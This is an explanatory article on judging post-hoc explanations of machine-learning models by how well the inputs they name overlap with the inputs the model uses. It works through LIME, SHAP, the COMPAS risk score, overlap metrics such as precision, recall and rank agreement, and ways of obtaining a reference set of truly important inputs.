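# Judging an explanation by whether it names the inputs the model uses

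## What does it mean for an explanation to use the same inputs as the model?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A separate procedure, called an explainer, produces it after the model is built. Courts, banks and hospitals rely on models that outsiders cannot follow because the calculation is too complicated or a company keeps it secret. Developers offer post-hoc explanations as a way round this problem, but an explanation can read well and still be wrong about the model. One check is to compare the inputs the explanation presents as important with those that are important to the model.

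A model here is a function that turns inputs into an output. The inputs, also called features or variables, may be columns of a table, words of a text or pixels of an image. In a small model, anyone can see which inputs matter. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, print a decision tree that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes, and no arrest for anyone else aged 26 or older. For the remaining younger people, the prediction depends on the number of prior crimes and any juvenile record. The tree uses only age, prior crimes and juvenile record. A model simple enough to read this way is called transparent. Most explainers exist for models that are not transparent, such as large neural networks.

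Explanations take a few common forms. An explainer may give each input an attribution, which is a number showing how much the input mattered and in which direction. Or it may produce a decision rule of the form "if certain conditions hold, then this outcome follows". The rule presents the inputs in its "if" part as the important ones. For texts and images, the explainer usually highlights words or pixels. If a model labels the review "This movie is great. I love it." as positive, the highlights might fall on "great" and "love". Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Highlights on the snow rather than the animal would have revealed this.

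### How LIME, SHAP and gradients arrive at attributions

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a model's output without examining the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the case in question, for instance by deleting words or changing values in a table, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, usually giving more weight to copies close to the original. This linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one, and its coefficients are the attributions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) expresses the aim as a formula. If f is the model, x the original case, x′ an altered copy and a the list of attributions, LIME chooses the a that minimizes the average of [(x′ − x)·a − (f(x′) − f(x))]². The attributions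 should predict how the output changes when the input changes slightly, so they depend on which altered copies the explainer makes.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It starts with a baseline value in place of every input, then restores the inputs one at a time. An input's attribution is the average change in the output when it is restored, taken over every possible order. Suppose a loan model gives a score of 0.2 when it has neither income nor debt, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone and 0.9 with both. Income adds 0.3 if it is restored first and 0.6 if second, so its attribution is 0.45. Debt adds 0.1 or 0.4, which averages to 0.25. The two attributions sum to 0.7, the difference between the baseline score and the final one, and SHAP guarantees this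 for any model. With K inputs there are 2 to the power K combinations to try, so the software generally samples them or takes shortcuts to reduce the computation.

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. Computing it for a neural network takes little computation because training uses the same calculation. In the simplest version, the gradient is the attribution, and the inputs whose gradients have the largest absolute values count as the most important. A word cannot change by a tiny amount, so the calculation uses the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Raw gradients tend to be noisy, as Subhash and colleagues note, and one remedy is to average them over many slightly different versions of the input. A gradient also describes the model only at a single point.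 If an input has already pushed the output to a level where a little more or less of that input makes no difference, its gradient is close to zero, even if the input did a lot to bring the output to that level.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and output agreement

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its output. Researchers often conflate the two. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's internal weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation that simply repeated users' own answers about which inputs they would rely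 on would be perfectly plausible to them, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

Even if people work better with an explanation, it may not name the inputs the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping human judgement of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one.

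A third quality, output agreement, applies only to explanations that can make their own predictions, such as a set of rules or a surrogate model. Guidotti and colleagues call it fidelity and define it as how accurately an interpretable model imitates the black box. One measures it with ordinary accuracy scores, but compares the explanation's predictions with the black box's outputs instead of real-world outcomes. If a rule list gives the same answer as the model for 900 of 1,000 defendants, its output agreement is 90 percent. Subhash and colleagues, like Lyu and colleagues, instead use "fidelity" as another word for faithfulness.

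Output agreement is easy to compute, but using it to measure faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind a family of tests and leave open whether it is true. Lyu and colleagues reject it with a strong counterexample, which is that many sorting algorithms return the same sorted list through quite different steps.

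### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses this gap to argue against explaining black boxes at all. An explanation that always agreed with the model would make the model redundant, so any explanation worth having is sometimes wrong. More importantly, she writes, even an explanation that performs almost identically to the black box "might use completely different features".

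A hypothetical lender's model approves everyone whose income is above a certain level. In the lender's records, everyone above that level owns a home and nobody below it does. A surrogate that approves homeowners therefore has 100 percent output agreement with the model on those records, even though the two share no inputs. Home ownership is a stand-in input, meaning one that the model does not use but that correlates with an input it does use.

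The surrogate's match with the model depends on the records containing no rich tenants. If the two agreed on every conceivable applicant, changing income alone could never change the model's answer, because it cannot change the surrogate's. The model would then not be using income. Rudin's argument therefore needs inputs that are correlated in the data used to measure agreement. This is a mild condition, since age, income, education and criminal record are correlated in almost any table about people.

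### The COMPAS case

Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. She writes that most models that predict re-arrest depend explicitly on age and criminal history but not explicitly on race. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with, so an explainer could produce the rule that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black" and match the model's outputs fairly well while misdescribing what the model computes. She believes something close to this happened with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk score widely used in American courts. Its maker, Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, does not publish the full calculation.

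*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression converts a weighted sum of inputs into the probability that COMPAS rated a person higher than low, which covers scores of 1 to 4 on a ten-point scale. Its inputs were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, the degree of the current charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The weight for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.6. For a man between 25 and 45 who had no priors, faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, the published weights give a probability of about 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is black. ProPublica's finding that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score,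 other things being equal, comes from this difference.

Rudin treats this regression as an explanation of COMPAS and objects that ProPublica should not have concluded that the two shared important features. This is slightly unfair to ProPublica, which built the regression to test for racial disparity and was describing a pattern in the scores when it wrote that race was "quite predictive of a higher score". But Rudin is right that the two need not share important features. ProPublica's regression gives a weight of 0.686 to an input she does not mention, reoffending in the two years after the assessment. COMPAS cannot have used that, because it had not happened yet.

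It is harder to tell whether COMPAS uses race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to rebuild part of the score from public records. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which tended to belong to people with no criminal history. Inputs other than age should add almost nothing to these people's scores, so the lowest scores should show the effect of age alone. According to the COMPAS documentation, these scores should lie on a straight line, but they fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 up to about 50 and by 0.021 after that. The researchers subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 with a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 with boosted decision trees. The researchers hypothesise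 that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

The same analysis gives reasons for caution. Criminal history also predicted the remainder poorly, although according to the documentation it is part of the formula. If the method can hardly detect an input that is supposed to be there, its failure to detect another is weak evidence that the other is absent. The researchers had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse, and they state that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. They also fault ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published regression sorts people into three age bands. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because people aged 18 and 24 fall in the same band. If the black defendants within a band tend to be younger, the weight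 for race will absorb some of the effect of age.

Equivant's published formula for the violence score contains age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and a scale for vocation and education. It does not contain race, and the AI Incident Database, a secondary source, reports that race is not among the 137 variables COMPAS collects. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* puts the number of inputs to the risk assessment at six and describes most of the 137 as "needs factors" that the assessment does not use. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score alone. The two figures may be compatible, if the company counts a whole scale as one input. The published formula does not fully describe the calculation, however. When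 the researchers pointed to the bent line for age, the company replied that its guide was an informal description for practitioners and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope.

ProPublica's regression certainly used race, and it certainly used at least one input that COMPAS did not. The evidence that COMPAS leaves race out of its formula is the company's documentation, which nobody outside the company can check. Rudin and her colleagues infer that race has little influence beyond age and criminal history, which Rudin describes as "entirely possible". The stronger claim, that COMPAS uses only age and criminal history, has no support, because the documentation also lists work, education and substance abuse.

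### Overlap and its two errors

If matching outputs cannot show that an explanation relies on the same inputs as the model, one can compare the inputs directly. The named set is the inputs the explanation presents as important, and the reference set is the inputs that are important to the model. Overlap is the degree to which the inputs in the named set are also in the reference set. When the explanation consists of attributions, the named set is often the k inputs with the highest attributions, for some chosen k.

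COMPAS can serve as a trial run. The named set is every input in ProPublica's regression. The reference set is the inputs to the general risk score that Rudin and colleagues report from the company's documentation, assuming the documentation is right.

| Input | In ProPublica's regression | In the documented COMPAS score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | yes | yes |
| Criminal record | yes | yes |
| Race | yes | no |
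| Sex | yes | no |
| Current charge | yes | no |
| Later reoffending | yes | no |
| Age at first arrest | no | yes |
| Work and education | no | yes |
| Substance abuse | no | yes |

The explanation names two of the inputs the model uses. It also presents race, sex, the current charge and later reoffending as important, but these are false positives because the model does not use them. Its false negatives, the inputs that matter to the model but that it leaves out, are age at first arrest, work and education, and substance abuse. Subhash and colleagues sort many existing measures of faithfulness by which of these errors they detect, though the measures they review mostly do so by altering the input and watching the output.

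Which error does more harm depends on who is reading the explanation. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change in order to be approved. A false positive leads the applicant to change something that will make no difference. For a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, a false negative is worse, because expert knowledge will rule out a few false leads but an omission could hide a discovery. Both errors matter to an auditor looking for discrimination, since a false positive can lead to an unfounded accusation, which is Rudin's complaint about ProPublica, and a false negative can conceal a real reliance on race. Subhash and colleagues cite work by Slack and others in which an adversary deliberately caused this kind of omission in LIME and SHAP.

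An explainer can easily avoid one of these errors by making the other more often. If it listed every input, it would never leave out one the model uses, and if it listed only its top-ranked input, it would seldom include one the model doesn't use.

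## How is the overlap calculated?

Precision and recall are the standard measures of the two errors. Precision is the share of the named set N that is also in the reference set R, or |N ∩ R| / |N|, where |N ∩ R| is the number of inputs in both sets. Every false positive lowers it. Recall is the share of R that the explanation names, or |N ∩ R| / |R|, and every false negative lowers it. For ProPublica's regression in the COMPAS table, precision is 2/6 and recall is 2/5.

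Recall alone favors long explanations, since listing all nine inputs in that table would score 1, and precision alone favors short ones, since naming only age would also score 1. Researchers therefore often combine the two. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2|N ∩ R| / (|N| + |R|), or 4/11 for the regression. Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one, which gives 2/9. For any single case, F1 and intersection over union rank explanations in the same order, because F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the intersection over union. If the two sets are the same size, precision, recall and F1 are equal.

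These formulas count only exact matches, so an explanation gets no credit for naming an input the model doesn't use, even if that input correlates closely with one it does use. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an explainer for correlated inputs, adds a second version of intersection over union that treats correlated inputs as one group. It reports the exact and grouped scores separately, which is sensible because the grouped score doesn't distinguish the input the model uses from others correlated with it.

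### Order and direction

A set of inputs doesn't show which one mattered most or whether it raised or lowered the output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they would say two explanations of the same output disagree. Of the 25, 21 counted different top inputs as a disagreement, 19 counted opposite signs, and 18 counted a different order among the top inputs. Sixteen looked at the order of particular inputs, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

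The researchers turned these answers into six measures for comparing one explainer with another. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, later used the same six formulas to compare an explainer with a reference taken from a model's own weights.

Four of the measures take the k inputs with the largest attributions for the model and for the explanation, count the matches and divide by k. They differ in what they count as a match. Suppose a model has ten inputs, A to J, and the four most important are A+, B−, C+ and D+, in that order, where the sign gives the direction of the effect. An explanation ranks A+, C+, B+ and E+ as the top four.

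| Measure | What counts as a match | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In both top fours | A, B, C | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | In both, at the same position | A | 1/4 |
| Sign agreement | In both, with the same sign | A, C | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | In both, with the same position and sign | A | 1/4 |
| Intersection over union | In both, out of the five inputs in either | A, B, C | 3/5 |

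Rank agreement is a harsh measure. B and C are each only one place out, but neither counts. An explanation that listed E, A, B and C would get a rank agreement of zero, although it names three of the four inputs in the right order.

Krishna and colleagues choose the top k by absolute size, ignoring signs until the lists are complete. An input like B, which lowers the output, can therefore still be included. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula as feature agreement but defines the top k as the k largest elements of the list. Applied to signed weights, that definition would put B at the bottom of the model's ranking and replace it in the top k with a weaker positive input.

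The remaining two measures compare how the model and the explanation order a chosen group of inputs, which can be all of them. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of pairs that both put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of inputs in the group and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. For example, if a user selects inputs A, B and C, and the model ranks them A, B, C while the explanation ranks them A, C, B, the two orders agree on two of the three pairs, so pairwise rank agreement is 2/3. The squared differences sum to 2, so the rank correlation is 0.5.

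A measure that covers every input can give a very different result from one that covers only the top few. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a film review in which several explainers highlight roughly the same words, and most of the explainers highlight "technically". Yet the average correlation between their full rankings is 0.01, measured by Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The coefficient can be low even when the top words match, because most pairs contain only lower-ranked words. If two rankings of a 50-word text had the same first four words in the same order and the other 46 in random order, 1,035 of the 1,225 pairs would lie entirely within those 46, and the coefficient would average only 0.16.

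### What a random explanation would score

In the worked example, an explanation that chose four of the ten inputs at random would, on average, have 40 percent of its choices among the model's top four. There are 210 ways to choose four inputs from ten. Of these, 24 contain exactly three of the model's top four and one contains all four, so a random explanation reaches a feature agreement of 3/4 or more about 12 percent of the time. One such score is weak evidence that the explainer does better than chance. An average of 3/4 over a hundred cases would be much stronger evidence, provided the explainer did not give the same list each time.

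More generally, with n inputs, random lists of k inputs have an average feature agreement of k/n. Rank agreement averages 1/n for any k, because each position has a one in n chance of holding the right input. If the signs are random too, sign agreement averages half of k/n. Random rankings average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance on the first measure but a moderate match on the second.

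Published scores can look quite different when compared with these baselines. In *CID*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) compare their explainer with three others on a diabetes dataset, using feature agreement with k = 4. It scores 0.46, 0.57 and 0.53 against them, and Conti and colleagues conclude that it offers a complementary view of the model. The dataset has eight inputs in its standard form, so random lists would average 0.5. Agreement this low could come from an explainer that finds what the others miss or from one that picks at random. Their explainer also did better than the others on this dataset in tests that alter the input, which is separate evidence against random picking.

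One can correct for chance by subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing by one minus the chance level. The 3/4 in the worked example becomes (0.75 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 0.58. None of the six measures includes this correction.

### Choosing k

If k covers every input, feature agreement has to be 1 because both lists contain everything. Once k is more than half of n, the two lists must share at least 2k − n inputs. Krishna and colleagues use k = 5 for COMPAS data with seven inputs, so any two lists share at least three inputs and score at least 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. After correction for chance, a score of 0.8 is only 0.3.

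If a model relies about equally on six inputs and k is 3, the top three are close to arbitrary, and an explanation can score lower for naming the other three. If the model relies on only two inputs, a k of 5 adds three inputs to the reference set that hardly matter. When researchers know how many inputs the model uses, that number is the natural choice for k. Otherwise, they can show the scores for a range of k values.

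Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, tested how much the choice of k matters for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement between explainers generally rose as k approached the length of the text. LIME and a version of SHAP already agreed well at small k, while pairs with low or medium agreement came to agree more as k grew. Changing k could therefore change which explainers seemed to agree.

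Their alternative sets k separately for each text and explainer. A word enters the named set if its attribution is higher than those of both its neighbours and above the average for the text. This gave about 4.5 words per text for the version of SHAP they tested and 7.3 for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Compared with small fixed values of k, the rule raised the agreement of integrated gradients with other explainers, but it brought no improvement over fixed values above 5. When the aim is faithfulness, the rule can also create false negatives even if the attributions are right, because it drops an important word that stands next to a more important one.

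### What an average can hide

Some researchers average the score over many values of k to avoid choosing one. The top-ranked input then counts at every k, and lower-ranked ones count only at larger values. If the model's top three inputs are A, B and C, in that order, an explanation that lists A, H and J scores 1, 1/2 and 1/3 as k goes from 1 to 3, for an average of 0.61. One that lists B, A and H scores 0, 1 and 2/3, for an average of 0.56. The first explanation scores higher, although it includes only one of the model's top three inputs and the second includes two.

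The score also depends on the range of k. Agarwal and colleagues say they average their scores over all possible values of k. On a home-loan dataset with 23 inputs, that should give a random explainer a feature agreement of about 0.52, but they report 0.149. This is almost exactly the value expected if k ran only from 1 to 6, roughly the top quarter of the inputs. A reader who took the description literally would think the random explainer did far worse than chance.

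Averaging over cases also hides how scores vary between people. A mean feature agreement of 0.75 could come from explanations that all get three inputs out of four right, or from perfect explanations for three quarters of people and ones that get no inputs right for the rest. Dai and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on details such as the hospital's name. If the explanations name these details for men but fever and heart rate for women, doctors will distrust the model's output for men and accept it for women. An average over all patients would hide this difference, so they compute the scores separately for each group.

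Some explainers also give different answers for the same case, because they rely on random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) runs SHAP five times on each case and uses two measures of how often the top input changes. Suppose that for every applicant, four runs put income first and one puts debt first. Four of the ten pairs of runs disagree, so the pairwise rate of change is 40 percent. But the share of applicants whose five runs do not all agree is 100 percent. An applicant who receives one explanation may care more about the second figure.

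### Keeping the size of the attributions

All the measures so far treat an input just below the cutoff the same as one far below it. With a cutoff of four, the fifth input doesn't count at all, even if its attribution almost equals that of the fourth, which counts in full. A measure that uses the attributions themselves avoids this cutoff. It divides the absolute values on each side by their total, so that they sum to 1, and then adds up the smaller of the two values for each input. If p and q are the resulting lists, the overlap is Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ), which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no input in common.

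In the worked example, the model's importances are 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.15 for C, 0.10 for D and 0.05 for E, and the explanation gives 0.50, 0.15, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. The smaller values for each input are 0.40, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, which sum to an overlap of 0.80. Swapping D and E lowers the overlap by only 0.05 because both have small importances. The explanation also has the wrong sign for B, and a stricter version that gives no credit for opposite signs would lower the overlap to 0.65. Dividing the original sum of 0.80 by the sum of the larger values, 1.20, gives 0.67, a version of intersection over union that keeps magnitudes. Conti and colleagues use the same ratio to compare probability distributions inside their explainer.

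These scores need a baseline too, because an explanation that gave all ten inputs an equal 0.10 would carry no information but would have an overlap of 0.45 with the model in this example. Magnitudes also mean different things in different explainers, and 24 of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought they were not directly comparable. LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares still measure different things after each set is scaled to sum to 1.

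Pearson's correlation also uses the magnitudes, but it can differ sharply from a rank correlation. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. In one, Pearson's coefficient is 1 to the precision of the computer, although the ranks differ a great deal. In the other, the ranks by absolute size are identical, but Pearson's coefficient is −0.83. Reporting only one of the two coefficients would hide a large difference between the attributions.

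### Why agreement between explainers is not faithfulness

Krishna and colleagues used their measures to compare six common explainers and often found little agreement. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. For a model that sorts news texts by topic, they set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1, although random lists would score only about 0.02. Agreement was sometimes much higher. On regions of images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95.

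Part of the pattern comes from how the explainers work. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input's value. But the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Explainers that share a calculation can be expected to agree, and they will also share any mistake the calculation produces.

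Explainers can also disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things about the same input. An explainer has to replace each input it removes, either with a value drawn without regard to the other inputs or with one that fits them. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a toy model in which one input, x₄, contributes exactly 2x₄ to the output. The first method recovers this term. The second adds a curved component, because x₄ is correlated with another input that the model uses.

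If there is a single correct reference set, disagreement between explainers limits how good they can be. One minus the intersection over union behaves like a distance, so two explanations that are far from each other cannot both be close to the reference. If their intersection over union is 0.2, at least one of them scores 0.6 or less against the reference. Agreement does not show that explainers are good, since two can produce the same list and both be wrong. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) advise against grading explainers by their agreement with one another, arguing that without an external reference, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

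Developers can raise agreement between explainers by training the model differently, without changing the explainers. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to make plain and integrated gradients agree. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between those two rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement between LIME and the averaged gradients rose from 56 to 79 percent, although neither was part of the training.

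## How can anyone know which inputs matter to the model?

Every formula for overlap needs a reference set, but nobody can look one up for the models that most need explaining. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that a model whose important inputs were known would not be a black box. Researchers work around this problem in five main ways, and each depends on an assumption.

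| Source of the reference set | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Read it off a transparent model | An explainer that works on simple models also works on complex ones |
| Plant an input in the training data | The model came to rely on the planted input |
| Generate the data by a known formula | The model uses the same inputs as the formula |
| Remove inputs and watch the output | The output for an altered case shows what the model used in the original case |
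| Ask people which inputs matter | The model relies on the same inputs as people do |

### Transparent models and the LIME test

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested LIME on transparent models in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced it. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and for each collection trained two models on 1,600 reviews to tell positive ones from negative ones. The inputs were the words, without their order. The models were a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression, which gives most words a weight of zero. The researchers limited both models to at most ten words for any single review, and these words formed the reference set.

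LIME and three other explainers then named up to ten words for each of the 400 remaining reviews. Parzen built a smooth approximation of the whole model and chose the ten words with the largest gradients. A greedy method removed the words that contributed most to the predicted label, one at a time, until the label changed or it had removed ten. A random method picked ten words by chance.

The score was recall, averaged over the test reviews. LIME's recall was above 90 percent for both models on both collections. Parzen's was low overall, probably because a model with so many inputs is hard to approximate. The greedy method did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect on the output.

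This is good evidence that LIME seldom missed a word in the reference set, but recall alone favors long explanations. If a tree used four words for a review, a ten-word explanation that included all four would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.4.

The reference sets for the trees may have been incomplete too. LIME alters a review only by deleting words, so it can never name a word the review doesn't contain. But a decision tree can depend on the absence of a word, for example by classifying a review as positive because "boring" does not occur. LIME's recall exceeded 90 percent, which would have been impossible if the reference sets had contained many absent words. The test therefore probably didn't count LIME's failure to name such words as false negatives.

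The models were also easy cases. The logistic regression has almost the same form as LIME's surrogate, a weighted sum of a few words. People can understand both models without an explainer. Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to more complex models, including forests of 1,000 decision trees, but they had no reference set for these, so they judged the explanations in other ways.

### Inputs that matter globally and locally

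In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) got a less favorable result for LIME. They generated points with eight inputs and sorted them into six groups with a decision tree that used three of the inputs. Each group had its own linear rule for setting the labels, also based on three inputs. They trained a random forest and a set of boosted trees on these data, chose one point in each group, and ran LIME 100 times on each point.

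LIME mostly named the inputs that divided the groups. For the random forest, these inputs dominated in three of the six groups, and LIME often missed the inputs in the group's own rule. The result depended on how far LIME's altered copies were from the original point. When the researchers reduced the spread to a tenth of its usual size in one of the three groups, LIME picked out the three local inputs.

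This result is compatible with a recall above 90 percent because the two experiments used different reference sets. In the LIME test, the correct answer was the set of words a tree used to reach its output. Zhang and colleagues counted only the inputs in the group's final rule as locally important, so LIME got no credit for naming the inputs that had put the point in that group. Those inputs affect the output only if they change enough to move the point into another group. Whether an explanation should include them depends on how large a change it is meant to cover.

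As published, the labeling rule would give every point the same label. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, the active ones have a weight of 1, and a point gets the label 1 if the weighted sum is at least zero, which it always is. Presumably the researchers used a different cutoff or range. A more basic problem is that they took their reference set from the rule that produced the data, while LIME was explaining a forest trained on those data.

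### Why the formula behind the data is not the model's own basis

The method is attractive because a known formula provides a reference set for any model, however complex. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (Barr, Xu and colleagues, 2020) generates tables with three kinds of inputs. Informative inputs appear in the formula for the labels, redundant inputs are random mixtures of the informative ones, and nuisance inputs are pure noise. In the paper's simplest test, the label depended on one of two unrelated inputs. A logistic regression learned a weight of 11.98 for that input and 0.04 for the other, so the model did use the formula's input.

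In another test, Barr and colleagues trained a neural network on two informative inputs, then trained a similar one with two redundant and two nuisance inputs added. The formula stayed the same, but the SHAP attributions changed considerably. They describe this as an effect on SHAP, but it could equally be an effect on the network. The redundant inputs carry information about the label, and the second network may have used them. If it did, attributions to those inputs would be correct, although a comparison with the formula would count them as false positives.

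Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised this objection to testing explainers on such data. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with four inputs, A, B, C and D. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model can learn to use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An explainer that correctly names C and D then has zero overlap with the formula's inputs, while one that wrongly names A and B has perfect overlap.

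High accuracy can sometimes rule out that a model uses only an input correlated with the one that determines the label. Suppose the label equals A, and C matches A in 95 percent of cases. A model that used only C would be wrong in the other 5 percent, so a model with 99 percent accuracy must be using something else. But if C always matches A in the data, accuracy is no evidence of which one the model uses.

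In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found a case like this in models for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by lines. In one of their datasets, every graph contained either a small house-shaped pattern or a ring of five nodes, and the model had to tell which. The house has one more line than the ring, so a model could either recognise the shape or just use the average number of lines per node, which was 2 for graphs with a ring and 2.08 for graphs with a house. Three kinds of neural network all reached 100 percent accuracy.

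The researchers scored each explanation by how reliably it gave higher attributions to nodes in the reference set than to other nodes, with random attributions scoring about 0.5. They tried two reference sets, one made up of the nodes in the pattern and one of the nodes with more than three lines. These are the scores for integrated gradients on two of the networks:

| Reference set | Graph isomorphism network | Graph echo state network |
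|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the house or ring | 1.0 | 0.776 |
| Nodes with more than three lines | 0.412 | 1.0 |

When the reference changed from the pattern to the alternative, integrated gradients went from looking perfect to worse than random on the isomorphism network, and from mediocre to perfect on the echo state network. Neither the models nor the explanations had changed. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the echo state network had learned to use the number of lines. They infer this from the explanations, so their argument assumes the explainers were working properly. A second explainer's score on the echo state network also rose from 0.769 to 1.0, which makes a coincidence less likely.

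Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* describes two more problems with such datasets. A model that predicts poorly may not use the formula's inputs at all, even if no other inputs would give the right labels. Some of the reference sets are also so easy to find that naming a random node or line recovers them.

### Independent inputs in separate clusters

To prevent a model from learning stand-ins, Agarwal and colleagues designed a generator whose inputs vary independently. It produces points in widely separated clusters. In each cluster, every input has a 25 percent chance of affecting the label, and the generator gives each one a random weight between −1 and 1. By default, there are 20 inputs and ten clusters, so about five inputs matter in each cluster. Those inputs are the reference set for every point in the cluster.

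The researchers support this design with a theorem that assumes independent inputs, well-separated clusters, and a single clear ranking of influential inputs in each cluster. Under these assumptions, the most accurate model relies on the same top inputs as the formula, in the same order. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model ranked the inputs differently in some cluster, one could construct another model with the correct ranking. The researchers assert, without deriving it, that this other model would be more accurate, which contradicts the premise that the first model was the most accurate.

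Even if the theorem is right, it covers only the most accurate model possible. Agarwal and colleagues make the much stronger claim that "any accurate model" trained on the data will follow the reference. Their neural network reached 90.32 percent accuracy on the synthetic data and their logistic regression 81.76 percent. The logistic regression has a single list of weights for the whole dataset, so it cannot follow ten different rules.

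The independence assumption also fails for the dataset as a whole. The generator centers one cluster at 6 on the first input and 0 on the others, the next at 6 on the second input and 0 on the others, and so on. The inputs are independent within a cluster, but across clusters a high value on the first input makes a high value on the second unlikely. More importantly, a model must use these inputs to determine which cluster's rule applies, even when they have no effect on the label within the cluster. They are like the dividing inputs in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, and the reference set may leave them out.

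Akhavan Rahnama gives an example with two inputs and four clusters. The reference for one cluster excludes the horizontal input, but the nearest boundary between the neural network's two outputs depends on that input. An explainer that named it would describe the network correctly but lose points for doing so.

Removing correlations also removes much of the difficulty of real data, because an explainer that confuses correlated inputs could still do well when the inputs are uncorrelated. Agarwal and colleagues computed their published overlap scores using the weights of logistic regressions as the reference, rather than the generator's reference sets.

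### Planting inputs, removing them and asking people

Researchers can also choose the training data so that a particular input predicts the label, and then test whether explainers name it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. They trained it on 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color or pose.

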